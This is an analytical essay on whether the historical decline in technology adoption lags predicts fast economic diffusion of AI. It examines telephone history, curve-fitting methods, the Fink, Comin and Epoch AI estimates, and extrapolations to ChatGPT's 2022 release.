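# Using the historical decline in technology adoption lags to forecast how fast AI will spread through the economy

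## What the argument from adoption lags claims

Technology diffusion is the spread and deepening of a technology's use across people, firms and institutions. Economists have measured it since the 1950s and found that new technologies now reach most countries far sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century. This finding suggests that if the delay has shrunk from many decades to a few years, artificial intelligence (AI) should also change the economy within years.

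The forecast treats AI as a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that most of the economy comes to use and that leads to further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. It also does not distinguish between several events that can happen decades apart: a technology arrives in a country, people there start using it, they come to use it heavily, and output or employment eventually changes as a result. The telephone went through all of these stages, and the records are good enough to date most of them.

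### From invention to economic impact: the telephone

A technology's *adoption lag* in a country is the number of years between its invention and its first arrival there. For the telephone, the count starts in 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell invented it in the United States. Nobody kept a register of first telephones, so economists infer the date of arrival from later data on use. Comin and Hobijn did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008) and found an average lag of 47 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to newer inventions in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, and they estimate an average lag of 51 years for the telephone across 49 countries. The estimated lag was about a year or less in a tenth of those countries and 92 years or more in another tenth.

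An adoption lag describes a whole country and is a very poor guide to how many people there use the technology. The relevant measure for that is *uptake*, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, however little. The United States had the telephone from the start, so its adoption lag was as short as possible. Yet the US Census Bureau's table *Selected Communications Media* shows that only 35% of American households had telephone service in 1920, 44 years after the telephone was invented. The share rose to 41.6% in 1929, fell to 31.3% in 1933 during the Depression, and did not pass its 1929 level until 1942. It crossed one half in 1946, 70 years after the invention, and reached 90% in 1970.

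Uptake also differs from *deployment*, which means only that someone has made a technology available. A house with a telephone wire running past it but no telephone inside counts towards deployment but not uptake.

*Intensity of use* is how much people use a technology once it has arrived: calls or kilowatt-hours per person, say, or hours of AI use per worker. According to PBS's *Telephones*, the United States had about 18 telephone lines per thousand people in 1900, and Americans made almost 8 million calls a day, mostly for business. That comes to 38 calls per person per year. By 1997 there were about 735 lines per thousand people. Mitchell and Donyo (1994), in *Utilization of the U.S. Telephone Network*, report that in 1960 the average line carried 205 calls a month, at a time when roughly a quarter of households still had no telephone. (The Census Bureau's figure for that year is nearer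 a fifth.)

Adoption rates don't show how intensively a technology is used. The figures for 1900 work out at nearly 180 calls per line per month, not far below the 1960 level. The few early subscribers, presumably mostly businesses, already used their lines heavily, so calls per person could grow mainly because more people got a line. Other technologies were adopted widely first and used heavily later. Narayanan's 2025 slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an early example from AI. 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

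The last is *economic impact*, a measurable change in productivity, output, profits or employment that the technology causes. Causation is hard to establish because telephones may make a country richer, but richer countries also buy more telephones. Röller and Waverman (2000), in *Telecommunications Infrastructure and Economic Development*, tried to separate the two effects by modelling the supply and demand for telephone investment jointly with economic growth. They used 20 years of data from 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and attributed about a third of those countries' growth to telecommunications, or roughly 0.59 of 1.96 percentage points a year.

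The study found that the effect on growth was about twice as large in countries with more than about 40 lines per 100 people. With roughly two people per household, that is close to one telephone in every home. The Census Bureau's series shows the United States nearing that level in the 1960s, about ninety years after Bell's telephone. This date is only a rough estimate, because the study estimates a level of penetration, not a date. The threshold also may not carry over to AI, because a telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people have one, whereas a firm can profit from AI even if none of its neighbours use it.

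The delay that matters at this last stage is the *impact lag*, the number of years between a technology's first commercial use and its visible effect on national productivity. Either this lag or the adoption lag can fall without the other.

### The S-shaped curve

Within a country, uptake tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few non-users are left. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the share of land that farmers in the American Midwest planted with hybrid corn. Fink and colleagues take his work as the starting point for the literature.

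A small example shows where the shape can come from. Suppose a district has 1,000 firms, and 20 of them own a new machine. Every year each owner shows the machine to one firm, picked at random from the whole district, except that no two owners pick the same firm in the same year. A firm that sees the machine buys one if it has none. In the first year nearly all the visits reach firms without the machine, so the number of owners roughly doubles. On average the count runs about as follows:

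| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the machine | 20 | 40 | 78 | 149 | 276 | 476 | 725 | 925 | 994 |

The largest increase, about 250 firms, comes in year 6. After that, growth slows because most visits go to firms that already own the machine. The machine never improves, and no firm changes its mind about it. An observer who stopped counting in year 3 would see 15% uptake and might well call it a niche product.

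Other models explain the same shape by differences among firms rather than contact between them. In these models, the firms with the most skilled staff or the most to gain buy first, and the rest follow as the case for buying gets stronger. Under either explanation, three numbers define the curve: its start date, its steepness and its final height.

The adoption lag bears on the first of these. If the machine had reached the district three years after its invention instead of thirty, every entry in the table would come 27 years earlier, but the climb from 20 firms to 994 would still take eight years. Comin and Mestieri make a similar separation with real data in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). They find that the curves for telephone lines in different countries have much the same shape, shifted sideways where the telephone arrived late and downwards where people used it less.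 A fall in adoption lags shifts the curves sideways, to earlier dates. It doesn't establish whether they have also become steeper, or how much each user does with the technology, which a count of users doesn't measure.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the argument from adoption lags goes as follows.

1. Adoption lags have fallen for two centuries.
2. AI belongs to the same series of technologies.
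3. Therefore AI will spread through the economy in years, not decades.
4. Therefore its economic effects will come in years as well.

The historical claim is the best supported of the four. Fink and colleagues' estimates of the average adoption lag range from 117 years for spinning machinery of 1779 to two years for 4G mobile networks. The inferences also depend on two assumptions that don't follow from the data on arrival. Inferring rapid spread from short adoption lags requires that uptake and intensity inside countries have sped up along with arrival. Rapid spread would then bring rapid economic effects only if the impact lag is short, or at least has been shrinking too.

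There is not much left to forecast about AI's arrival in different countries. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The telegraph and the automobile took around four decades to get that far. WIPO attributes ChatGPT's speed to networks and devices that were already in place. People still disagree about what happens after arrival, and they fall into three broad camps.

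The first camp accepts all four steps and holds that the trend points to AI spreading through the economy in years rather than decades. WIPO's data support the camp's claim about arrival, but WIPO does not take the last step, warning that new inventions do not automatically turn into economic growth.

The second camp holds that quick uptake need not bring quick economic impact. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they accept that AI belongs with earlier general-purpose technologies but reject the conclusion that its economic effects will come quickly. They also dispute the claim of rapid spread, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion" because instant access to a chatbot removes one obstacle but does not change people's habits, organisations or laws.

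The third camp rejects the premise that AI belongs in the same series as earlier technologies. Its members argue that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of its own *adoption work*, meaning the integration, data preparation, process redesign, training, testing, compliance and approval needed to put a technology to use. They still expect AI to spread and have effects rapidly, but they base this on what AI can do rather than on the historical trend.

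The first and third camps make similar forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, puts both under a single "rapid diffusion" position. They are better kept apart, because different evidence counts against each. Evidence that most firms with AI tools barely use them would seriously weaken the extrapolation from past technologies. Someone who expects much more capable systems to overcome the obstacles could dismiss that evidence, as Sarma and colleagues note that proponents already do with today's productivity figures. The third position is therefore less vulnerable than the first, but also harder to test with data from weaker systems.

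### Why the speed matters for AI risk

If AI spreads slowly, institutions get time to adapt. Regulators can watch what goes wrong among early users before most people depend on the technology, courts can settle who is liable, and schools and employers can change what they teach. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this. In their guide, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, with many points where people can intervene. They favour policies of resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms. If the whole chain took two or three years, much of the opportunity to intervene would be lost, since passing a law and bringing it into force can easily take that long.

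Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how much lead time they assumed and how they defined artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better).

Slow diffusion does not give policymakers more time to prepare for every risk, however. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Policy on jobs and education can reasonably wait for signs of those effects, but policy on safety and security cannot, because a dangerous capability may matter long before most firms have any use for it. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs only one capable system, even if few businesses have adopted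 AI.

They also describe a case in which capabilities advance quickly inside the laboratories while the wider economy hardly changes. Outsiders would then see little of what was happening, and stable economic statistics would be poor evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute part of this, since they hold that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. But their own case on safety rests more on a separate claim than on slow diffusion. They claim that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving how to give them the right goals, and they say explicitly that a reader could reject this claim and still accept their economic argument.

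## How adoption lags are measured and how far they have fallen

Economists estimated the telephone's average adoption lag, about fifty years, by fitting curves to the number of telephones in each country. Comin and Hobijn devised the method. Comin and Mestieri extended it in 2018 to measure how intensively countries used a technology as well as when it arrived, and Fink and colleagues applied it in 2026 to a longer list of technologies. The three studies use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the data were independent.

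### How a curve yields an arrival date

Researchers estimate adoption lags from a database of how much of each technology a country had or used in a given year, such as tonnes of steamships, telegrams sent, kilowatt-hours generated and cars on the road. These totals rise when more people adopt a technology and when each user does more with it. The S-shaped curve describes only the growth in users, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that it fits badly once the data include how much each person uses the technology. The method therefore uses a different curve, from a model of how technologies improve.

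In the model, a technology is a stream of versions, each slightly more productive than the last. A country that gets the first version *D* years late stays *D* years behind on every later one. It accumulates versions from then on, and a wider range of them makes the technology more productive. The second year of versions doubles the range, while the forty-first adds very little to it. Use therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the years since arrival, steeply at first and then more slowly.

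For one country and one technology, the equation that Comin and Mestieri estimate is

$$y_\tau = \beta_0 + \beta_1 + y + \beta_2 t + \beta_3\left[(\mu-1)\ln(t-\tau-D) - (1-\alpha)(y-l)\right] + \varepsilon$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $y_\tau$ is the logarithm of the amount produced with the technology in year $t$. For cars or computers, the number of machines takes its place.
- $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ the adoption lag, so $t-\tau-D$ is the number of years since arrival.
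- $y$ is the logarithm of national income and $l$ that of population, so $y-l$ is the logarithm of income per head.
- $\beta_0$ stands for general conditions that affect all technologies alike, such as overall productivity.
- $\beta_1$ is a constant for this technology in this country. It contains the intensity of use.
- $\beta_2$ is a steady trend, and $\beta_3$ measures how strongly demand responds to cost and productivity. Both are the same in every country for a given technology.
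- $\mu$ reflects how easily one version substitutes for another, and $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income. The economists take these from other research, at 1.3 and 0.7.
- $\varepsilon$ is the error, meaning whatever the rest does not explain.

Economists can tell a late arrival from low intensity of use because a late arrival leaves the curve still bending, while low intensity lowers the curve without changing its shape. This is because the lag is inside the logarithm and intensity is in a constant. Suppose a technology reached country A in 1880 and country B in 1910. Between 1920 and 1930, the years since arrival go from 40 to 50 in A and from 10 to 20 in B. With the average demand response that Comin and Mestieri estimate, the logarithmic term alone raises use by about 36% in A and about 160% in B. If the technology also reached country C in 1880, but people there use a third as much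 of it as in A, C's curve is lower than A's at every date but also rises by about 36% over the decade.

Comin and Hobijn first fit their version of the equation to the United States, whose data they trust most, to estimate $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$. They then hold those values fixed and estimate the constant and the lag that best fit the data for every other country. Finally, they discard estimates that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and those with very wide margins of error. Comin and Mestieri use the United States, Britain and France to estimate $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$.

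Comin and Hobijn measure the adoption lag for steamships from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. They estimate that steamships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan's date is later than Argentina's, even though Japan had more tonnage, because its curve was steeper. Each date is the one most consistent with the bend in a country's whole tonnage series, not the date its first steamship docked. Events such as wars can distort that bend. The equation explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of the country's merchant fleet.

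Comin and Hobijn also ran the procedure on simulated computer data in which they had set the lags themselves, and recovered them to within about two weeks. This suggests the arithmetic works, but because they generated the data from the model the procedure assumes, the test doesn't show that real countries follow that model.

### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

The published version of Comin and Hobijn's study gives an average lag of 45 years, slightly below the 47 in their 2008 draft. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Comin and Hobijn remark that "this trend cannot go on forever". At that rate, a lag of six years would fall to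 zero for technologies invented about 14 years later. The two later studies instead estimate a percentage decline, under which the lag never reaches zero.

Comin and Mestieri cover 25 technologies in 139 countries and find an average adoption lag of 42 years. They focus on the gap between seventeen rich countries (including Japan), which they call Western, and the rest. For each year later a technology was invented, its lag was about 0.8% shorter in the Western group and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere. According to these fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years after Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them about three years after.

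The estimated decline in adoption lags changed little when Comin and Mestieri repeated their analysis under six other sets of assumptions, such as letting the bend differ between countries or dropping the years when a technology was already becoming obsolete. The yearly decline stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% in Western countries and between 1.0% and 1.1% elsewhere.

Intensity went the other way. Averaged over all the technologies, non-Western countries used them at 47% of the Western intensity, and the newer the technology, the wider the gap. The fitted ratio is 55% for a technology of 1820 and about 24% for one of 1983. (These are ratios of a model parameter, not of telephones or tractors. In the model, a 1% difference in intensity goes with a difference of about 4.6% in the amount produced with the technology.)

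When Comin and Mestieri fed both trends into a model of economic growth, the income gap between the two groups widened 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only lags change, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. Poorer countries were getting new technologies much sooner than before, but according to the model they fell further behind in the twentieth century because they used them so much less.

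This result comes from a simulation that assumes technology drives productivity. The intensity parameter also includes the effects of anything specific to one technology in one country, such as missing roads or a lack of credit for buying machines. Even so, the simulation gives a reason not to treat early arrival as a measure of economic impact.

### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues kept the method and added six technologies: electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). The full set covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, with an average lag of 41 years. The table below shows some of their estimates. Its last column gives the number of countries with a usable estimate out of those with any data.

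| Technology | Invention date | Average lag (years) | Usable countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 of 68 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 of 53 |
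| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Adoption lags also fell within single industries, so the overall decline doesn't come only from a shift toward types of technology that spread faster. In steelmaking, the average lag was 66 years for the methods of 1855, 48 for the electric furnace of 1907 and 14 for the oxygen furnace of 1950. In transport, it was 119 years for steamships, 78 for passenger railways, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger aviation.

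Fink and colleagues regress the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention. Over the whole period, the lag falls by 1.1% for each later year of invention. When they split the technologies at 1990, they find a sharp break in the trend.

| Yearly decline in the lag | Invented before 1990 | Invented after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Advanced economies | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Developing economies | 1.0% | 5.4% |

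The adoption lag halves for every 75 years later a technology is invented at the earlier rate, and for every 12 years at the later rate. The choice of rate makes a large difference even over short periods. Extending the earlier trend to 2009 gives a lag of about 12 years, while the estimate for 4G is two years.

The paper's abstract puts the lag at "15 years (post-2000)", but this figure needs correcting. The only technologies in the data from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, and their estimated lags average about five years. Fifteen is much closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

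### What the faster decline after 1990 rests on

Only three of the technologies date from after 1990, and all three are mobile networks. The regression uses 90 country-technology pairs, which makes the margin of error on the 5.7% look small. But anything peculiar to 4G affects every country's 4G figure, so the trend effectively rests on three observations, dated 1991, 2001 and 2009. The estimate for advanced economies uses only 12 pairs and is barely distinguishable from zero, and Fink and colleagues themselves advise caution about it.

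They measure these networks by the number of people who live within range of a signal, which shows deployment rather than uptake. For the older technologies, the data count telegrams sent, cars in use or electricity generated, all of which require people to be using the technology. What the data measure therefore also changes at the 1990 break. Successive mobile generations are also upgrades to one system. The portable phone itself, which Fink and colleagues date to 1973, took 14 years.

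The starting dates differ as well. The lags for 3G and 4G start with the first public service, in Japan in 2001 and in Norway in 2009. The lag for solar power starts with a silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and the one for electric cars with a prototype that General Motors exhibited in 1973. A lag that starts in the laboratory includes the years it took to turn the invention into something worth buying, which a lag that starts at a commercial launch leaves out. Using the same kind of starting date for every technology would narrow the gap between the fast and slow ones, though nobody can say by how much without redoing the estimates.

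Average adoption lags for young technologies come out too low because they leave out the countries that have yet to adopt them. The network data end in 2023, 14 years after the launch of 4G, so no measured lag for 4G can be longer than 14 years. Similarly, an economist estimating telephone lags in 1890, 14 years after Bell's invention, could have found only short ones. The median country in Fink and colleagues' telephone sample would not get the telephone for another 40 years.

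The same objection is weaker for the long decline up to the 1980s. Personal computers had been around for decades by the end of the data, nearly every country with figures had a usable lag estimate, and 99% of those estimates were 19 years or less. Some bias may remain, since only 64 of the 139 countries have figures for computers, and the poorest are probably over-represented among those without them.

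More awkwardly, for several technologies the estimated average lag is close to the number of years between the technology's launch or invention and the start of its data. The series for 2G, 3G and 4G start nine, six and three years after launch, and the estimated average lags are eight, seven and two years. For electric cars, the series starts 37 years after the invention date and the average lag is also 37 years. This may be because agencies start counting a technology at about the time it arrives. But the method estimates the arrival date from the early bend of the curve, and a series that begins when most of the network is already in place shows little of that bend. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore reflect statisticians publishing coverage figures sooner.

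One flaw may understate the decline. A regression on logarithms has to drop lags of zero or less, which removes the eight shortest lags among the 98 usable pairs for mobile networks. If most of these belong to 4G, which has the lowest estimates, dropping them makes the decline look less steep than it was.

### Missing countries and slow technologies

Across all 31 technologies, 57% of the country-technology pairs gave a usable estimate, down from 65% in each of the earlier studies. The share is 39% for the three mobile networks. Comin and Hobijn attribute the missing estimates to noisy records, to series that begin long after the technology arrived, and to countries where use followed a path inconsistent with the model, as in some African states that went through civil war or decolonisation. The averages therefore mainly describe countries with good records and stable histories. It is hard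 to know which way this biases the trend, because early adopters drop out when the data start late, while countries that went through upheaval drop out regardless of date.

Comin and Mestieri picked major technologies with wide coverage in rich and poor countries and assumed that these represent everything invented over the period. Inventions that stayed in a handful of countries could not enter the sample, so the results apply to technologies that eventually succeeded.

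Even among the technologies that succeeded, some recent inventions had long lags. Solar power's lag was 56 years, compared with 51 for the telegraph. Electric cars took more than twice as long as personal computers, though Fink and colleagues give both the same invention date. Early starting dates account for part of these exceptions, but they are probably too large to be explained by measurement error alone. WIPO attributes the difference to what each technology needs around it, such as a new network of charging stations for electric cars. It also points to regulation. A genetically modified crop takes about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval.

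Many recent technologies in the sample are digital and could use networks built for earlier ones, so the date of invention may partly be a proxy for whether a technology had such networks to use. Leaving out solar, wind and electric cars lowers the average lag for technologies since 1950 from about 17 years to about 11. A forecast for a new technology would then depend on whether it is more like the digital technologies or more like solar, wind and electric cars, which the fitted trend cannot determine.

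### Why the data cannot show whether use has deepened faster

The argument from adoption lags also needs people to put a technology to heavy use sooner than they once did. Fink and colleagues seem at first sight to have evidence on this. They find no trend in intensity of use among advanced economies, and take this to mean that these countries use new technologies as fully as old ones, thanks to good infrastructure and institutions.

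The result follows from the definition of intensity. Tonnes of steel and numbers of telegrams have no common unit, so the method expresses each country's intensity relative to the advanced-economy average for the same technology. That average is therefore zero for every technology, including spindles, telephones and 4G, and a line fitted through the averages is flat regardless of how intensity actually changed. The estimated slope is zero to seven decimal places. Comin and Mestieri find the same flat line and state in a footnote that it holds by construction.

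The measure is informative for developing economies because it compares them with rich ones. Fink and colleagues put developing economies' average intensity at 53% of the advanced level. For technologies invented before 1990, relative intensity fell by 0.3% with each later year of invention, in line with the earlier finding of divergence. For those invented after 1990, it rises by 1.2% a year, and for 4G it reaches 135% of the advanced level. The 4G data again measure coverage, so the convergence is in how far the signal reaches relative to each country's income, which is quite different from how much people do with it.

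None of the three studies can therefore show whether Americans or Germans now put a new technology to heavy use sooner than their grandparents did. Comin and Mestieri allowed $\beta_3$, which governs how sharply the curve climbs after arrival, to differ between technologies, and found that it did not vary significantly. This is weak, indirect evidence against a general quickening of the climb. A quickening might have shown up in $\beta_3$, but it could also have shown up in the trend term $\beta_2$, which differs from one technology to the next.

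## The case that the trend points to years rather than decades

Extrapolators can make their case even if AI is an ordinary technology. Adoption lags fell for two centuries in industries as different as steelmaking and communications, so whatever shortened them is probably still doing so. The likely causes also favour AI. A chatbot on a phone needs no new network, and it brings immediate benefits, which WIPO finds also speed a technology's spread. Information travels faster than it did when engineers learned of new machines from letters and newspapers. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States produced more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but about 25% a month later.

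Improvements to AI also spread quickly. A factory owner who wanted a better steam engine had to buy and install one, but most people with an internet connection can use a new version of an AI model almost as soon as it is released. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that developers paying for Anthropic's models moved almost all their use to the newest one within two months of its release.

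### Extending the adoption-lag trend to 2022

Fink and colleagues do not forecast AI's adoption lag, but the coefficients of their regression are enough to work one out:

$$\ln D = \rho + \omega\,(\text{year of invention} - 1820)$$

Here $D$ is the lag in years, $\rho$ is the logarithm of the fitted lag for a technology of 1820, and $\omega$ is the proportional change for each later year of invention. For all countries together, $\rho$ is 4.350 and $\omega$ is −0.0111. Suppose AI counts as an invention of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is 202 years after 1820, so

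$$\ln D = 4.350 - 0.0111 \times 202 = 2.108, \qquad D = e^{2.108} \approx 8.2 \text{ years.}$$

The same sum with the other fitted lines gives the following.

| Technologies and countries in the fit | $\rho$ | $\omega$ | Lag for 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies, all countries | 4.350 | −0.0111 | 8.2 |
| All technologies, advanced economies | 3.673 | −0.00678 | 10.0 |
| All technologies, developing economies | 4.538 | −0.0122 | 8.0 |
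| Invented before 1990, all countries | 4.255 | −0.00923 | 10.9 |
| Invented after 1990, all countries | 11.96 | −0.0570 | 1.6 |

Taken literally, the second and third rows mean that AI should reach poor countries two years sooner than rich ones. That would be very odd, since rich countries have nearly always adopted new technologies first. The difference between eight and ten years is an artefact of extrapolating straight lines. The line for developing economies starts higher and falls faster, so it drops below the line for rich economies after about 1980.

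For a technology invented in 2009, the last year of invention in the data, the line through all technologies gives a lag of 9.5 years and the post-1990 line gives 3.3. Most of the disagreement therefore exists before any extrapolation. Over the next 13 years, the post-1990 line more than halves, to 1.6 years, while the other falls by about an eighth. The post-1990 line is based on the coverage of three mobile networks, so 1.6 years might be a sensible forecast for a new generation of mobile network, but there is little reason to apply it to anything else.

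Even the long trend is a loose guide to any single technology. For 1973 it gives 14 years, which is right for personal computers and much too short for electric cars, at 37. It gives about 17 years for solar power, which took 56. If AI missed the line by the same proportion as solar power, its lag would be about 26 years, and if it missed by the same proportion as 4G, under two. (The comparison is rough, because these are ordinary averages and the line describes logarithms.)

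ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days, so AI's adoption lag is already shorter than any in the table. Extrapolators can say that their method was too cautious. But a lag near zero can't get much shorter, so the case for years rather than decades has to rest on how fast AI spreads within countries after it arrives.

### Uptake in American households

Epoch AI supplies the most useful evidence on that. It used a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig showing the share of American households with various technologies, from electricity to the internet. For each technology, Epoch AI measured how long it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, then fitted a line through the times at each threshold. The fitted time to 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000.

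Extended to 2022, the trend lines give about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%. At that pace, 70% of households would have AI by about 2035. The shape of the curve matters little over so short an extrapolation. A straight line through the rounded figures for 1900 and 2000 gives 12 years to 70%, and a constant percentage decline gives 14.

ChatGPT spread much faster. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used it weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months after that. It calculated these figures by multiplying ChatGPT's reported users by the American share of visits to its website. The figures are for people, while the historical data are for households. This probably understates ChatGPT's relative speed, since a household counts as having adopted a technology even if only one member uses it.

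The trend line for time to 10% slopes slightly upwards, and it is flat when Epoch AI includes every technology on the chart. New technologies reached their first tenth of households no faster in 2000 than in 1900, and all of the acceleration came after they passed 10%. If the first tenth took about eight years throughout, the climb from 10% to 70% shortened from about 32 years to nine. This is evidence that the uptake curve became steeper, which adoption lags cannot show. It also means that ChatGPT did not continue a trend by reaching 10% in two years, because the time to 10% had not been falling. Its six months from 10% to 30% are more relevant, because the extrapolated trend gives two and a half years for that stretch.

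The selection of technologies is a more serious problem. Epoch AI kept only those that reached all four thresholds, which excludes the internet because it had not reached 70% by 2005, when the data end. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias but thinks it doesn't substantially change the conclusions. It may matter more than that, because it makes recent adoption look faster. A technology that entered homes in 1985 could qualify only if it reached 70% within 20 years, whereas one from 1900 had a century. Slow recent technologies therefore drop out while slow old ones stay in, so some of the decline would appear even if adoption had not sped up. The 17-year figure for 2000 also can't have been observed, because the data end only five years later.

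The fit still deserves some weight. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households and the telephone about six. Many slow technologies would have to be missing from the data to account for the difference between those times and the later ones. But the 13 years extrapolated from the household trend is probably too short, and even that is more than a decade.

### How quickly use evens out across the United States

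A technology can reach a country but stay concentrated in a few places. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of new technologies*, searched patents, job postings and company earnings calls for phrases associated with new technologies. They found that 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact came from just two areas, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. They also found that hiring for work with those technologies took around 50 years to disperse fully, and that it spread slowest for the most skilled jobs.

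Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, estimate that use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could even out across American states in two to five years. They call this roughly ten times faster than earlier technologies. Their measure is an index that divides a state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so that a state with exactly average use scores 1. They assume that each state moves towards 1 by a fixed proportion every quarter:

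$$\ln(\text{index next quarter}) = \beta \times \ln(\text{index this quarter})$$

The closer $\beta$ is to 1, the more slowly the states converge. Half of the gap closes in $\ln 0.5 / \ln \beta$ quarters. The researchers use 0.99 to represent twentieth-century technologies. At that value, a state that starts at twice the average is still at 1.4 times the average after 17 years and 1.1 times after 50. They then estimate $\beta$ from the change in Claude use between August and November 2025.

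| Source of $\beta$ | $\beta$ | Time to close half the gap | Time to close 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for earlier technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |
| Simple regression | 0.77 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Corrected for sampling noise | 0.89 | 18 months | 5 years |
| Corrected, and weighted by population | 0.86 | 14 months | 4 years |

The correction is necessary because chance can look like convergence. If the August sample happened to contain unusually many conversations from Wyoming, the November sample would probably contain fewer, and Wyoming would seem to have moved towards the average when nothing had changed. Appel and colleagues avoid this by predicting each state's August use from its mix of occupations, which sampling noise does not affect. The corrected estimates imply slower convergence and are much less certain. The researchers cannot statistically distinguish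 the population-weighted estimate from no convergence.

Three months of data is a very short base for such a forecast, and the estimate soon changed. With data up to February 2026, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years. They were still converging, but more slowly. Across countries, however, use became more concentrated, as the top 20 countries' share, adjusted for population, rose from 45% to 48%.

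Five to nine years would still be far quicker than 50, but the shorter figure is for conversations with a chatbot and the 50 years is for jobs. An employer hiring for a new technology has to find people with the right skills and have work for them to do, whereas anyone with a browser can open Claude. A fair test would track job postings that involve AI from state to state, as Kalyani and colleagues did for earlier technologies. Use could also be equal across states but low, since every state would score exactly 1 if everyone used Claude for ten minutes a month.

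### Whether AI began in 2022, 2017 or the 1950s

The extrapolations above measure AI's lag from the release of ChatGPT. It could also be measured from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field of AI its name. The table applies Fink and colleagues' line for all technologies and countries to both earlier dates and compares the result with the time that passed before ChatGPT's worldwide release.

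| AI's date of invention | Lag on the trend (years) | Average arrival on the trend | Years until ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 17 | 1973 | 66 |
| 2017 | 9 | 2026 | 5 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2030 | 0 |

The trend's prediction barely changes between 2017 and 2022, but whether AI looks fast or slow depends heavily on the start date chosen. AI arrived eight years ahead of the trend if dated from 2022, but took about four times as long as the trend predicts if dated from 1956. The household comparison is just as sensitive to the start date. ChatGPT reached 10% weekly use in late 2024, a little over seven years after the transformer, and Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about eight. Counting from 2017 would therefore suggest that AI is spreading at an ordinary pace.

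In response to this objection, Epoch AI argues against any start date before about 2020, because earlier language models were much less useful. Counting from GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, adds only two years. Epoch AI is less sure whether to count from the transformer, partly because Google reportedly used transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before most people had heard of generative AI. If that use counts as adoption, AI had spread very widely by 2022 without its users having chosen it.

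It is best to date AI the same way as the technologies it is compared with. Epoch AI's household data seem to start when a product goes on sale. In those data, the telephone took about six decades to reach 70% of households, but in the Census Bureau's series it did not reach even half until 70 years after Bell's invention, so Epoch AI must have started counting well after 1876. For that comparison, 2022 is a fair start date for AI, or 2020 at the earliest. The post-1990 trend in adoption lags is also measured from commercial launches. The long trend mixes launches with laboratory prototypes, so 2017 is as defensible there as 2022.

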